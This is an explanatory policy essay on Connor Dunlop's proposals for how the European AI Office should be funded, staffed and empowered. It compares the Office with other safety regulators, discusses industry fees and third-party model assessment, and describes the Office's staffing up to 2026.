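# Connor Dunlop on how the European AI Office should be designed, funded and empowered

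## Dunlop, the AI Act and the new Office

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. While the Commission was setting it up, Connor Dunlop, a policy researcher in Brussels, argued that the EU should fund it at a level similar to the bodies that oversee medicines, aviation and nuclear power. He also argued that it would need the expertise to test models independently. He wanted binding rules for the companies behind the most capable models because he expected firms under a voluntary code to put commercial interests ahead of safety when the two conflicted.

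Dunlop was European Public Policy Lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body founded in 2018 that studies how data and AI affect people and society. According to the institute's biography of him, his job was "influencing and engagement" on European AI rules. Before joining, he worked in EU public affairs, where he led his team's work on the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal on who is liable for harm caused by an AI system. According to his OECD profile, *Connor Dunlop*, he had earlier worked at the UN Refugee Agency and The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, and his research ranged from assessing models before they reach the market to monitoring them afterwards.

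### What the Act regulates, and who enforces it

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. Companies must meet requirements before they put an AI system on the EU market, and the requirements get stricter as the risk to health, safety or fundamental rights rises. Dunlop described this design as a pyramid in a podcast interview with the journalist Justin Hendrix, *The EU AI Act Enters Final Negotiations* (Hendrix, 2023). A few banned practices are at the top. Below them are high-risk systems, such as those that schools or courts use, which carry most of the Act's duties. Lighter transparency rules cover another group, and the Act leaves much other AI unregulated.

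All of this assumes that someone knows what the system is for. But Jackson (2024), in *What is the EU's AI Office?*, describes a general-purpose AI model as having a wide range of purposes, some of which even its developer may not know, and gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example. (Dunlop's 2023 papers mostly call this a "foundation model".) According to Dunlop, the Commission knew about these models in 2021 but expected to regulate them when somebody deployed one in a high-risk setting.

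That plan creates a difficulty for, say, a small firm that builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of another company's model. The rules for high-risk systems include requirements on data, but the firm may never have had access to the data used to train the model, so it couldn't find and correct problems there. Dunlop thought full compliance was "arguably impossible" for a startup in this position, and said the negotiations had by then turned to sharing the burden between the model's provider (the company that develops it and places it on the market) and the businesses that build on it.

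*An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), an unsigned policy briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, pointed out that models tend to become more capable, and so riskier, as providers train them on more data with more computing power. It also noted that providers differ in how much control they keep over a model after release. A provider that offers its model through an online interface can still correct it, while one that has published the model for anyone to download has largely given up that ability. Because thousands of products may rely on one model, an error in it spreads to all of them.

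OpenAI had lobbied against having its GPT models classed as high-risk. Dunlop told Hendrix he could see the point, since some of the risk comes from where people use a model. He proposed dropping the high-risk label and asking what a provider should do to make a model safe before it goes to market. The final Act takes roughly this approach. Providers of general-purpose models have their own set of duties, and they have more if a model poses systemic risk, which in the Act means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. In the autumn of 2023, it was still undecided how to identify those models. The institute's briefing listed several possible criteria: spending on training, computing power, results on capability tests, the number of high-risk systems built on the model, or a user base above 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population.

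Supervision is divided in the same way. Only the Commission, through the AI Office, enforces the duties on providers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build with those models. In the hiring example, the Office supervises the model's provider, and a regulator in the small firm's own country supervises the firm. The Office also helps national authorities apply the Act consistently, as the Commission explains on its page *European AI Office*, and an AI Board of member-state representatives coordinates between them.

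The Office's supervisory powers grew in 2026 under an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law makes the Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model, such as a chatbot that a company runs on its own model. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office also gains authority over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, but national or sectoral bodies remain responsible for several fields, including policing, border control, the courts, finance and products that already have their own safety laws. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing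 AI Office's exclusive competence*.

### From an independent body to a Commission department

The 2021 proposal included none of this central machinery. It left enforcement to national authorities, with an AI Board to coordinate them. The European Parliament pushed for something stronger. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members steering the Act, circulated amendments that would replace the Board with an AI Office just short of a full EU agency, as PYMNTS reported in *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook*. In June 2023 Parliament adopted its position, which included the independent Office, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to its summary *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

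The Ada Lovelace Institute endorsed this plan as Parliament, the member states and the Commission were entering trilogues, the closed negotiations that produce a final text. Its briefing, dated October 2023 on the cover but September in the text, lists Dunlop as the contact. On the podcast, published on 1 October, Dunlop said that enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had rested mainly with national regulators and had run into trouble, so he wanted a central body that would apply the rules evenly. Some smaller member states had also said they lacked the technical staff to oversee the Act alone. The briefing quoted an even bleaker view, that only Spain among the EU's five most populous countries looked well prepared. Dunlop also expected a central regulator to learn on the job, as he thought the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had done, and so to narrow the gap between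 what AI companies know about their models and what governments know.

Parliament's plan included an advisory forum of companies, civil society and academics. Dunlop hoped for something more democratic and suggested that the forum could include a permanent citizens' assembly.

The negotiators reached a political deal on 8 December 2023 that kept the Office's name but placed it within the Commission instead of making it independent, as Social Europe reported in *The AI Act*. The Commission set up the Office before the Act became law. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it inside DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, with effect from 21 February, citing the urgency of preparing for the new rules. On 29 May the Commission announced that it would reorganise an existing unit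 into five from 16 June, with two advisers and Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997, as head, according to Kroet (2024) in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The Office is much less independent than the body Parliament had asked for. Parliament wanted a body with its own legal personality, accountable to Parliament and to the member states' Council. National regulators would have held all the votes on its management board, with the Commission present but without a vote, and its executive director would have been barred from taking instructions from any government or other body. The actual Office follows the Commission's internal procedures and DG CONNECT's annual management plan. Under a footnote to the Decision, it is not a "European Office" in the sense of the EU's financial rules.

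The Office in the European Parliament's text would, however, have had less power over providers than the one in the Act. Most of its tasks were those of a coordinator, such as advising, mediating between national authorities, coordinating joint investigations and issuing opinions. For general-purpose models, it would have held regular dialogue with developers, monitored compliance and kept track of large training runs. None of the listed tasks included fining a provider or ordering it to change a model. A compromise text from the trilogues, described in Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models*, would have let the Commission demand access to a model, order its provider to comply and impose sanctions. The Act kept much of this. The Office investigates possible infringements and helps prepare decisions, which the Commission takes.

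So the Office that emerged was less independent than Parliament's version and closer to real enforcement. Dunlop's reasons for a central body (even enforcement, pooled expertise, better information) don't obviously require a separate legal personality, and the briefing's chapter on the Office contains no argument for one. He also didn't object to the Commission's control when he discussed the Office after the deal, in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute*. He said there that it was urgent to set up the Office and resource it properly.

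As a department of the Commission, though, the Office also serves the Commission's other aims. The January 2024 Decision also tasks it with supporting the faster development and use of trustworthy AI, to promote European competitiveness and growth. Of the five original units, one deals with regulation and compliance and another with safety. The other three cover robotics and research excellence, AI for societal good, and innovation policy. Innovation policy includes stimulating the uptake of AI, according to the press release that CDE Almería reprinted as *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*. A sixth unit, for health and life science, has since joined them.

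### Who signed what

Dunlop's views on the Office are spread across interviews, joint papers and unsigned institute work, and these don't all commit him to the same degree.

The two interviews are the most direct evidence because they give Dunlop's own words. One is the Hendrix podcast of October 2023. The other, with the European AI & Society Fund, is undated, but he describes the AI Act deal as recent and 2024 as the year ahead, so it dates from around the start of 2024.

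The October 2023 briefing is the most detailed statement on how the Office should work. It is unsigned and gives the institute's position. There is good reason to think Dunlop shared that position, because Hendrix introduced the briefing as Dunlop's work and Dunlop defended its recommendations one after another, calling the well-resourced central regulator "our number one recommendation".

He wrote the rest with others:

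- "The value chain of general-purpose AI" (February 2023), with Sabrina Küspert and Nicolas Moës, is an institute blog post that the briefing's writers cite on how much control a provider keeps over a model after release.
- "Safe before sale" (December 2023), with Merlin Stein, draws lessons for AI from the way the FDA oversees medicines and medical devices. Dunlop told the European AI & Society Fund that the FDA has limitations and unique features, but that its use of outside evaluations throughout a product's life was worth copying.
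- Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, published on 28 June, turn to what happens after release. They want regulators to learn who uses a model, how they use it and what harm follows. They don't discuss the AI Office, though they do suggest that models in wide use in critical industries could count as posing systemic risk under the Act.
- Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, returned to the subject in October of that year, arguing that governments need to connect these kinds of information to see whether a particular use of AI caused a particular effect.

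The institute also lists "An infrastructure for safety and trust in European AI", subtitled "Mandating independent safety assessment", among Dunlop's featured work. The list doesn't include dates or co-authors.

The objections in these texts to how the EU built its Office concern three matters. The first is resources and independence: whether a Commission department can get the money and specialists the job demands, and use them without deferring to the Commission's industrial aims. The second is how much the Office can find out about a model without relying on the provider's own account. The third is power over providers, particularly whether anyone in Brussels should be able to hold back a model before its release.

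## Money, staff and independence

Dunlop's argument about money begins with the claim that AI affects many parts of society and will increasingly form part of the EU's digital infrastructure. The Ada Lovelace Institute made this claim in an unsigned briefing in October 2023. It noted that other infrastructure where safety and public trust matter most, such as civil nuclear power, civil aviation, medicines, road and rail, already has its own regulators. It concluded that the EU should fund its central AI functions "as much as, if not more than" those fields.

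To help pay for this, the Office would have the right to charge large developers a mandatory fee. A developer might start paying once its spending on training runs, or the computing power it used, passed a threshold. The institute did not specify the threshold or the rate.

Dunlop made the same demand under his own name in early 2024, when he told the European AI & Society Fund that the Office needed funding "on a par with" the bodies in those sectors. He gave a more practical reason there and didn't mention the fee. The UK, the US and others were setting up institutes to evaluate models independently, and the EU would need people with enough varied expertise to do the same.

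In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), Dunlop and Merlin Stein wanted the fee to protect the regulator's independence as well as raise money. Politicians who set a budget every year can cut it when their priorities change, but a fee written into law is harder to take away. On the amount, Dunlop and Stein said only that developers might cover part of the cost.

The case rests on comparisons with other regulators. In the UK, the Civil Aviation Authority had revenue of £140m and more than 1,000 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation had around £90m and 700 staff. The European Medicines Agency gets 80% of its funding from the companies it regulates, and the FDA gets about half of its roughly $8bn budget from fees. Both papers add that an EU body for AI should have far more money than the two UK regulators, because the EU is much bigger than the UK.

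### What parity would cost

Neither UK footnote turns the comparison into a budget, so the table below gives a rough illustration. It multiplies the UK figures by six, because Stein and Dunlop put the EU at more than six times the size of the UK. It compares the results with the €46.5m that Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported as the Office's 2025 budget, using figures from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The exchange rate, about €1.14 to the pound, follows from Transformer's dollar conversions.

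| UK regulator | Income | Income × 6 | In euros | Multiple of €46.5m | Staff × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Aviation Authority | £140m | £840m | about €960m | about 21 | over 6,000 |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | about £90m | £540m | about €620m | about 13 | about 4,200 |

The multiplication by six is the weakest step. A larger aviation market has more aircraft, airports and pilots to check, so the regulator's costs probably grow with it. A general-purpose model needs much the same testing whether ten million people use it or four hundred million, and few companies build one. Only 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for these models by mid-September 2025, according to Transformer. National authorities also do part of the AI Act's supervision, and the €46.5m excludes their spending. The periods may not match either, since the UK figures are yearly revenue and Transformer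 doesn't state what period the Office's money covers.

But the Office spends part of its budget on promoting AI, and people who can test the most capable models can earn far more elsewhere than most inspectors can.

Without scaling, the gap is smaller but still large. Britain's nuclear regulator alone has about €103m at the same exchange rate, more than twice the Office's reported budget. That budget figure predates the hiring of 2026, so the Office probably spends more now. It can also draw on separate projects. One of these, worth €9m from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, is meant to strengthen the Office's capacity to monitor general-purpose models, according to WiredGov's *Dispatch from Brussels* in July 2025.

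A bigger problem is that the argument for parity rests on analogy, and the cost of supervising reactors is a poor guide to the cost of supervising AI models. A firmer estimate would start from how many models the Office has to examine, how long that takes, and what it costs to employ people who can do it. The briefing gives no such estimate. Its comparisons are good evidence that the EU has spent little on AI supervision by the standards of other safety-critical fields, but they only weakly support any particular sum.

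### Would industry money bring independence or capture?

A regulator funded by the companies it supervises may become reluctant to upset them. If the fee is mandatory, a company can't stop paying after a decision it dislikes, but the fee's design still matters a lot. If companies paid for each approval, the regulator would earn more by approving more. A levy that rose with spending on training would reduce the regulator's income if it persuaded companies to train smaller models. It would be safer to work out the cost of supervision first and then divide it among the companies.

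Relying on a handful of developers for most of the money is also risky, because each would have a strong reason to fight over its share.

Stein and Dunlop worried most about regulatory capture through reliance on industry knowledge. The FDA sometimes has to rely on industry expertise in new areas that lack clear benchmarks, and they expected the same in AI, where companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. They wanted independent academic and government experts to counterbalance the industry's influence. A fee on companies could plausibly make the regulator less dependent on them for expertise, by paying for its own specialists, while making it more dependent on them for funding.

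Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission already charges very large platforms and search engines an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. Each company's share depends partly on its number of monthly users. It also depends on whether the company made a profit or a loss, according to The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025). The Star gave the rate as 0.05% of worldwide annual net income, but the law sets that figure as a ceiling.

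Meta and TikTok sued over their fees for 2023, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission decisions that set them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Digital Services Act* (2025), the Commission had made a procedural error. It had put its method for counting users in those decisions, when the law required a delegated act, a more formal kind of secondary legislation. The judges found no error in the duty to pay. They kept the effects of the decisions in place for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so that the Commission could adopt the method correctly and issue new decisions.

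This mostly favours Dunlop's proposal. The EU can make large technology companies pay for their own supervision, and it can do so through a Commission department, without creating an independent agency. Meta alone expected to pay €11m for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025), which is nearly a quarter of the AI Office's reported budget. But Meta and TikTok challenged the fees in court, and an AI fee would need its formula set in the right kind of legal act from the start.

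The case also shows why the basis of the fee matters. Meta and TikTok complained that the DSA fee fell too heavily on profitable firms while exempting loss-making rivals with many users, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. Such an exemption would be a serious weakness in AI, where a company can spend billions on training and still make a loss. The institute's suggested thresholds, based on training expenditure and computing power, would cover such a company.

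The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 has no comparable supervisory fee for model providers. OpenAI can now be charged the DSA's fee because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. But that fee pays for supervising ChatGPT as an online service, not for examining the models underneath. It is also capped at a share of net income, so OpenAI would owe little or nothing for a year in which it made a loss.

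### Oversight and promotion in one department

A fee would also leave the Office inside the Commission, which would still decide how many people the Office employs and what they do first, as it does for the DSA.

At an industry conference in February 2024, Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, gave the Commission's own reasons for wanting the Office in-house, as Greenacre (2024) reported in *European Commission launches artificial intelligence office to enforce new rules*. The Office would work alongside the teams that enforce the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. These teams already had "plenty of experts in algorithms", and the department's supercomputing branch was close by. Viola defended combining oversight with support for innovation by citing the need "to always look at the two sides of the coin". The support for innovation includes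 giving startups access to EU supercomputers and following projects that apply generative AI in fields such as genomics and climate modelling.

The argument about shared expertise has become stronger since then. ChatGPT now falls under both the DSA and the AI Act, and the 2026 amendments gave the Office authority over AI built into very large platforms. But sharing a department doesn't guarantee that the teams work together. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarised, saw the main remaining gap as institutional and urged the DSA team and the AI Office to connect their risk assessments.

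Others wanted the Office to do more to help companies. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, feared that it would burden European firms with too much procedure. In *Two Key Moves the EU's New AI Office Should Make*, written shortly before the Act entered into force, she asked the Office to put two jobs first. One was helping member states apply the Act, including through better access to supercomputers and shared "sandboxes", where companies can try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The other was finishing the codes of practice quickly, because a company that followed one could presume that it complied with the Act. She also warned that forcing companies to reveal trade secrets about their training data might drive some of them out of the EU.

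Much of this is compatible with what Dunlop wanted. Companies benefit from clear rules, and writing them takes the technical staff he was asking for. The conflict comes when there are too few people to do everything, because staff who are arranging access to a supercomputer can't examine models at the same time. Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations thought the aims themselves clashed. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* (2024), they questioned putting innovation, safety and regulation in one organisation. They suggested that if the Commission couldn't recruit outside scientists, the Office might have to concentrate on regulation and leave the promotion of AI to a new research institution.

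According to Uuk, *The New York Times* found in September 2026, drawing on more than 20 interviews, that fears about competitiveness had held back the Act's implementation and that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement. This is some evidence for Dunlop's worry about changing political priorities. His proposed fee could have protected the Office's budget, but it couldn't have stopped EU lawmakers from postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

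### How many people work on the Act

In February 2024 the Commission was planning an Office of around 100 people. That December, Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, counted about 85, of whom only about 30 worked specifically on implementing the AI Act. Axel Voss is a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act and belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. He wrote that the Commission had promised in December 2023 to add 80 staff for the Act, but seemed to have spread its people across the whole Office, including its work on international coordination and AI for social good.

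Voss wanted more than 200 people in the two units responsible for compliance and safety by the end of 2025. He took the number from a promise by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, that the Commission's DSA enforcement team would reach 200 by the same date. Supervisory fees pay for the DSA team's work but not the AI Office's. This is the pattern one would expect if Dunlop's argument is right, though one comparison can't prove that the fees made the difference, and the 200 was only a promise.

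By September 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer. In November it was seeking 53 more to run centralised enforcement and a regulatory sandbox (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). Growth was slower than these plans implied. In June 2026, asked whether the EU could oversee models like Anthropic's Mythos, Virkkunen told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

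Counts of the safety unit's staff vary a little. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the number at 36 in late July, days before the Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported 71 people in the safety and compliance units together, more than double the 30 or so that Voss had counted and about a third of what he had asked for.

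The Commission announced more staff for the Office as enforcement began. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported an additional 38 people. Politis described about 40 contract positions across the two units, which the Commission expected to become available during 2027. If these are the same posts, which seems likely because the numbers are so close, most of the new team wasn't at work when the powers took effect. Filling all 40 would bring the two units to about 111 people, a little over half of Voss's target.

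### Why more money might not be enough

The Office struggled to recruit in 2025 for several reasons, and a bigger budget would have fixed only some of them. It advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn seven figures. The Commission's pay scales left little room to offer more. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission hires only EU citizens and tries to keep a balance between 27 nationalities. Many European specialists had moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Transformer, which gathered these explanations from politicians and researchers, also found that the Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser more than a year after its launch.

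The Office did attract some strong people, including the Oxford researcher Jan Brauner, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. By August 2026 it also had a chief scientific adviser, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, according to Politis. Petropoulos and Reddel had feared that the Commission would fill this kind of post from its own ranks, but it chose an outsider. But applications for the job had closed in December 2024.

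The UK's institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began with £100m, more than double the Office's reported budget. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, some 90 of them technical. Transformer attributed the institute's faster growth partly to its freedom to pay above normal civil service rates, hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two of the AI Office's staff left for the institute in 2025.

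Dunlop's proposed fee could pay for more posts at the Office, but it wouldn't change the pay scales or the citizenship rule. The independent body that Parliament wanted might not have escaped these limits either, since EU agencies mostly hire under the same staff rules. To get the specialists Dunlop wanted, the EU would have needed to change its recruitment rules as well as spend more.

The British comparison also needs care because the UK institute has no law to enforce. Its staff can focus on studying models, whereas the Office also needs lawyers and investigators. The institute's resources give it no authority over AI companies. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) praised its success in drawing technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector, but pointed out that it still depends on the companies' goodwill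 to see their models. The EU has given its Office more legal power but fewer people to use it.

Campaigners have kept pressing for more staff. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts called on the Commission in an open letter to expand the 36-person team to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The site expected that, with so few officials, the Office would act mainly on complaints instead of checking companies systematically. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders in November 2026. They asked for the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about their computing power and test results. Voss's 200, the highest of these staffing targets, is less than a third of the workforce at Britain's nuclear regulator, before any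 adjustment for the size of the EU.

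## Access to models, independent assessment and the scientific panel

Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, and many of Dunlop's proposals were meant to narrow that gap. A company that trains a model chooses the data, runs the tests and decides what to publish, so officials may learn what the model can do at the same time as the public. In their Ada Lovelace Institute paper on the FDA, Stein and Dunlop cited ChatGPT, whose release surprised governments and left schools and universities to deal with AI-written homework. Expertise has also shifted towards industry, which hired 21% of AI PhDs in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023).

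When the UK set up an institute to test models, Dunlop welcomed it as a way to reduce the imbalance. But he told the European AI & Society Fund that he was waiting to see how much access developers would grant. He and his colleagues wanted EU law to guarantee that access.

### From the training run to the audit

In its October 2023 briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for developers to notify the AI Office or a national regulator when they began a large training run. It also wanted them to disclose how much computing power they used and what their capability tests found, because both help to show which models are most likely to cause harm. The Institute endorsed Parliament's list of further disclosures, including training data, the results of in-house audits and environmental impact.

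Stein and Dunlop saw a model for this in the FDA, which lets the maker of a medical device discuss its plans, such as the design of a clinical study, before it applies for approval. An AI company would report to the regulator before and during training, and again before and after release. The company would get early feedback, and the regulator would have time to prepare. To catch companies that stayed silent, Stein and Dunlop suggested a register of advanced AI chips, which regulators could update whenever the chips changed hands. But an EU register would miss the chips in the United States, where companies train many of the largest models.

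The briefing also called for third-party assessment before release, because a regulator with early notice of a powerful model still wouldn't know whether the developer had tested it properly. A notified body, an organisation that a member state authorises to check products, would examine the developer's documentation and quality controls with help from accredited auditors. The auditors would have full access to data and to the model's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model. An auditor can use an API to put any question to a model but can't see the numerical weights that produce its answers, and the briefing left open whether auditors should see those as well.

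### The evidence for outside assessors

Both papers state flatly that self-assessments, and audits by a firm the company hires, have "consistently" proved worse than accredited third-party or government audits. In footnotes, they cite research on other industries, including a review of studies on the independence of financial auditors and a 2013 paper on vehicle emissions testing, which found that stations with more local competitors passed more cars. Stein and Dunlop also cite a study of foreign companies listed in the United States to argue that audits improve when the regulator can inspect the information too.

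This is good evidence that auditors are lenient with customers who can take their business elsewhere, but weaker evidence that outsiders would assess AI models well. Accountants and emissions testers have settled standards to check against, and AI assessors mostly don't. An independent assessor may also know less about the model than the people who built it. The emissions study raises another problem for the briefing, because the testing stations were separate businesses from the car owners and still passed too many cars. This suggests that who chooses and pays the assessor matters more than whether the assessor is an outsider.

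Lisa Soder and Amin Oueslati, of the think tanks interface and The Future Society, thought the lack of standards made outside testers more necessary. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025), they pointed out that whoever tests a model has a lot of discretion over the method. A company that tests its own model can therefore steer towards the result it wants.

They also argued that independent assessment would help small European firms by giving them some credible information about the models they depend on. A car manufacturer can usually demand certificates from its suppliers, but a startup that builds on a large company's model has to accept the model as it is or do without it. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a similar point about the thousands of businesses that build on these models.

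### Researchers, incidents and near misses

A single official assessment can't cover everything people might do with a general-purpose model, and companies can game a one-off check, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. The briefing therefore proposed giving vetted researchers access too, as the DSA does with platform data. These researchers would look for weaknesses that developers and auditors had little reason to look for. Because this kind of testing can break a company's terms of service, the briefing also proposed a "safe harbour" to protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and retaliation.

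They would work through structured access, which limits how they can use, change or copy the model. The briefing recommended that companies release new models to the public in the same controlled way, starting with small numbers of people. It contrasted this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users while OpenAI still described it as a test version. Developers could publish a model's weights once the regulator was confident that they were managing the risks. Withholding the weights until then limits outside research, since outsiders can examine a model most thoroughly when they can download it.

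Once a model was in wide use, its provider would have to give users an easy way to report serious risks. The provider would fix what it could and alert the regulator to the rest. Whistleblowers and people harmed by AI could report incidents too, and the Office would publish serious ones, including near misses, where something went wrong but nobody was hurt. The briefing took this idea from aviation and said shared monitoring of incidents there had helped cut the risk of death by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Aircraft and pilot training also changed over that decade, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from the reporting.

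Stein and Dunlop acknowledged that vague rules let companies claim they didn't know what to report, but that no list can anticipate everything a general-purpose model might do. They suggested clear examples, some flexibility, and penalties for failing to report. They also noted that the FDA's incident reports catch fewer risks than its pre-sale reviews and post-sale monitoring requirements. Without the usage data they asked for in "Safe beyond sale", a regulator can't tell whether a hundred reports mean that a model is dangerous or just widely used.

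### What the 51 experts agreed to

To back its proposals on reporting, the briefing says that 96% of 51 experts supported "these mechanisms", meaning permanent groups of developers and other stakeholders, records of incidents and near misses, and reports from whistleblowers and affected people. It cites the institute's own UK report, but there the figure applies only to the idea that AI labs should report safety incidents and near misses to the state.

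The UK report doesn't name the survey, but the numbers match those of Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They asked experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. One statement was that these companies should report accidents and near misses to "appropriate state actors and other AGI labs". Of the 51 experts, 39 strongly agreed and 10 somewhat agreed, 96% in total. This supports near-miss reporting, but it isn't evidence about the other items on the briefing's list. The experts were also judging what companies should do, not what the law should require.

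Other answers bear on Dunlop's proposals too:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models | 98% |
| Give independent researchers API access to deployed models | 84% |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 78% |

The 98% is weaker support for Dunlop's main demand than it looks, because a company that commissions an audit chooses and probably pays its auditor, which is the arrangement distrusted in the briefing.

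Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they already knew when they invited 92 people to take the survey, and they suspected that its abstract wording had raised agreement. About half of the respondents worked at AI labs, which makes the result more impressive in one respect, because lab staff agreed with the statements more than academics did on average. Lab staff were less supportive of registering training runs, although the sample was too small to show a significant difference.

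### Secrets, shortages and who pays

Developers worry that outsiders will leak their trade secrets or the model itself. Stein and Dunlop accepted that the regulator would need a legal duty of confidentiality, and that different people should get different levels of access. Controlled interfaces and secure test environments can also reduce the risk. These safeguards are easier to apply when an assessor only needs to query a model. Assessors who have to inspect training data or weights need more careful vetting.

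There are also few qualified assessors. The briefing said that aviation, finance and cybersecurity had faced the same shortage, and named four organisations that already audited AI, including Apollo Research. But the institute's UK report warned that outside assessment could become "a point of failure" if policymakers overestimated what such a young industry could catch. To ease the shortage, Soder and Oueslati proposed that the EU require third-party assessment by default and exempt a provider only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. Guaranteed demand would draw new assessors into the market, and the AI Office would accredit them. The exemption is sensible, but the Office would have to check that providers had really searched.

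The hardest problem for independent assessment is money, because an assessor paid by a developer has a reason to please it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compared this with Enron, whose auditor earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. Assessors may also own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one. Soder and Oueslati pointed to the DSA, which requires yearly outside audits of the largest platforms, but the platforms pay for those audits themselves.

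Koivula and Tlaie proposed a shared fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each of the top AI companies might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10m to $50m. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. This would break the direct link between a company and its assessor. But the plan relied on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund, and companies that join voluntarily can also leave. Dunlop and Stein's mandatory fee would be more reliable, because they wanted it to give regulators enough money to hire third parties themselves.

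### What the Act and the code provide

The Act gives the Office much of the early notice that Dunlop wanted. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training exceeding 10²⁵ basic calculations, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model above that level poses systemic risk. The Office can then demand documents and information, and the Commission can evaluate the model through its API or source code and appoint outside experts to do this.

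Access to source code goes further than the API and data access in the briefing. But the Commission has to decide case by case whether to use these powers, and the Act doesn't include the briefing's proposal that every foundation model get an outside assessment before release. The voluntary code of practice fills part of this gap. As Koivula and Tlaie noted, it sets out situations in which signatories must get an independent assessment. A signatory can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is close to what Soder and Oueslati had suggested.

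Researchers got less, because the Act gives them no right to examine models comparable to their right to platform data under the DSA. They depend on the code, under which companies agree to let some outside evaluators test released models free of charge and not to retaliate against them. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but not near misses. The EU has therefore only partly adopted the measure that drew 96% support in the survey.

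### The scientific panel

The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of independent experts. Dunlop seems to have said nothing in public about this body. His nearest stated view is in the briefing, which said that regulators should use independent experts or auditors if they lacked the expertise to assess models themselves. His paper with Stein also recommended that regulators consult a committee when uncertain, as the FDA does. That committee would include experts and representatives of industry and the public. The EU has split these roles between the panel and the Advisory Forum.

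Article 68 of the Act establishes the scientific panel, and a Commission regulation of March 2025 sets out the details. Experts may not be employed by or have a contract with a model provider during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. They must publish their interests and may not take instructions from anyone. At least 80% must come from the EU or closely associated countries such as Norway, with no more than three from any one country.

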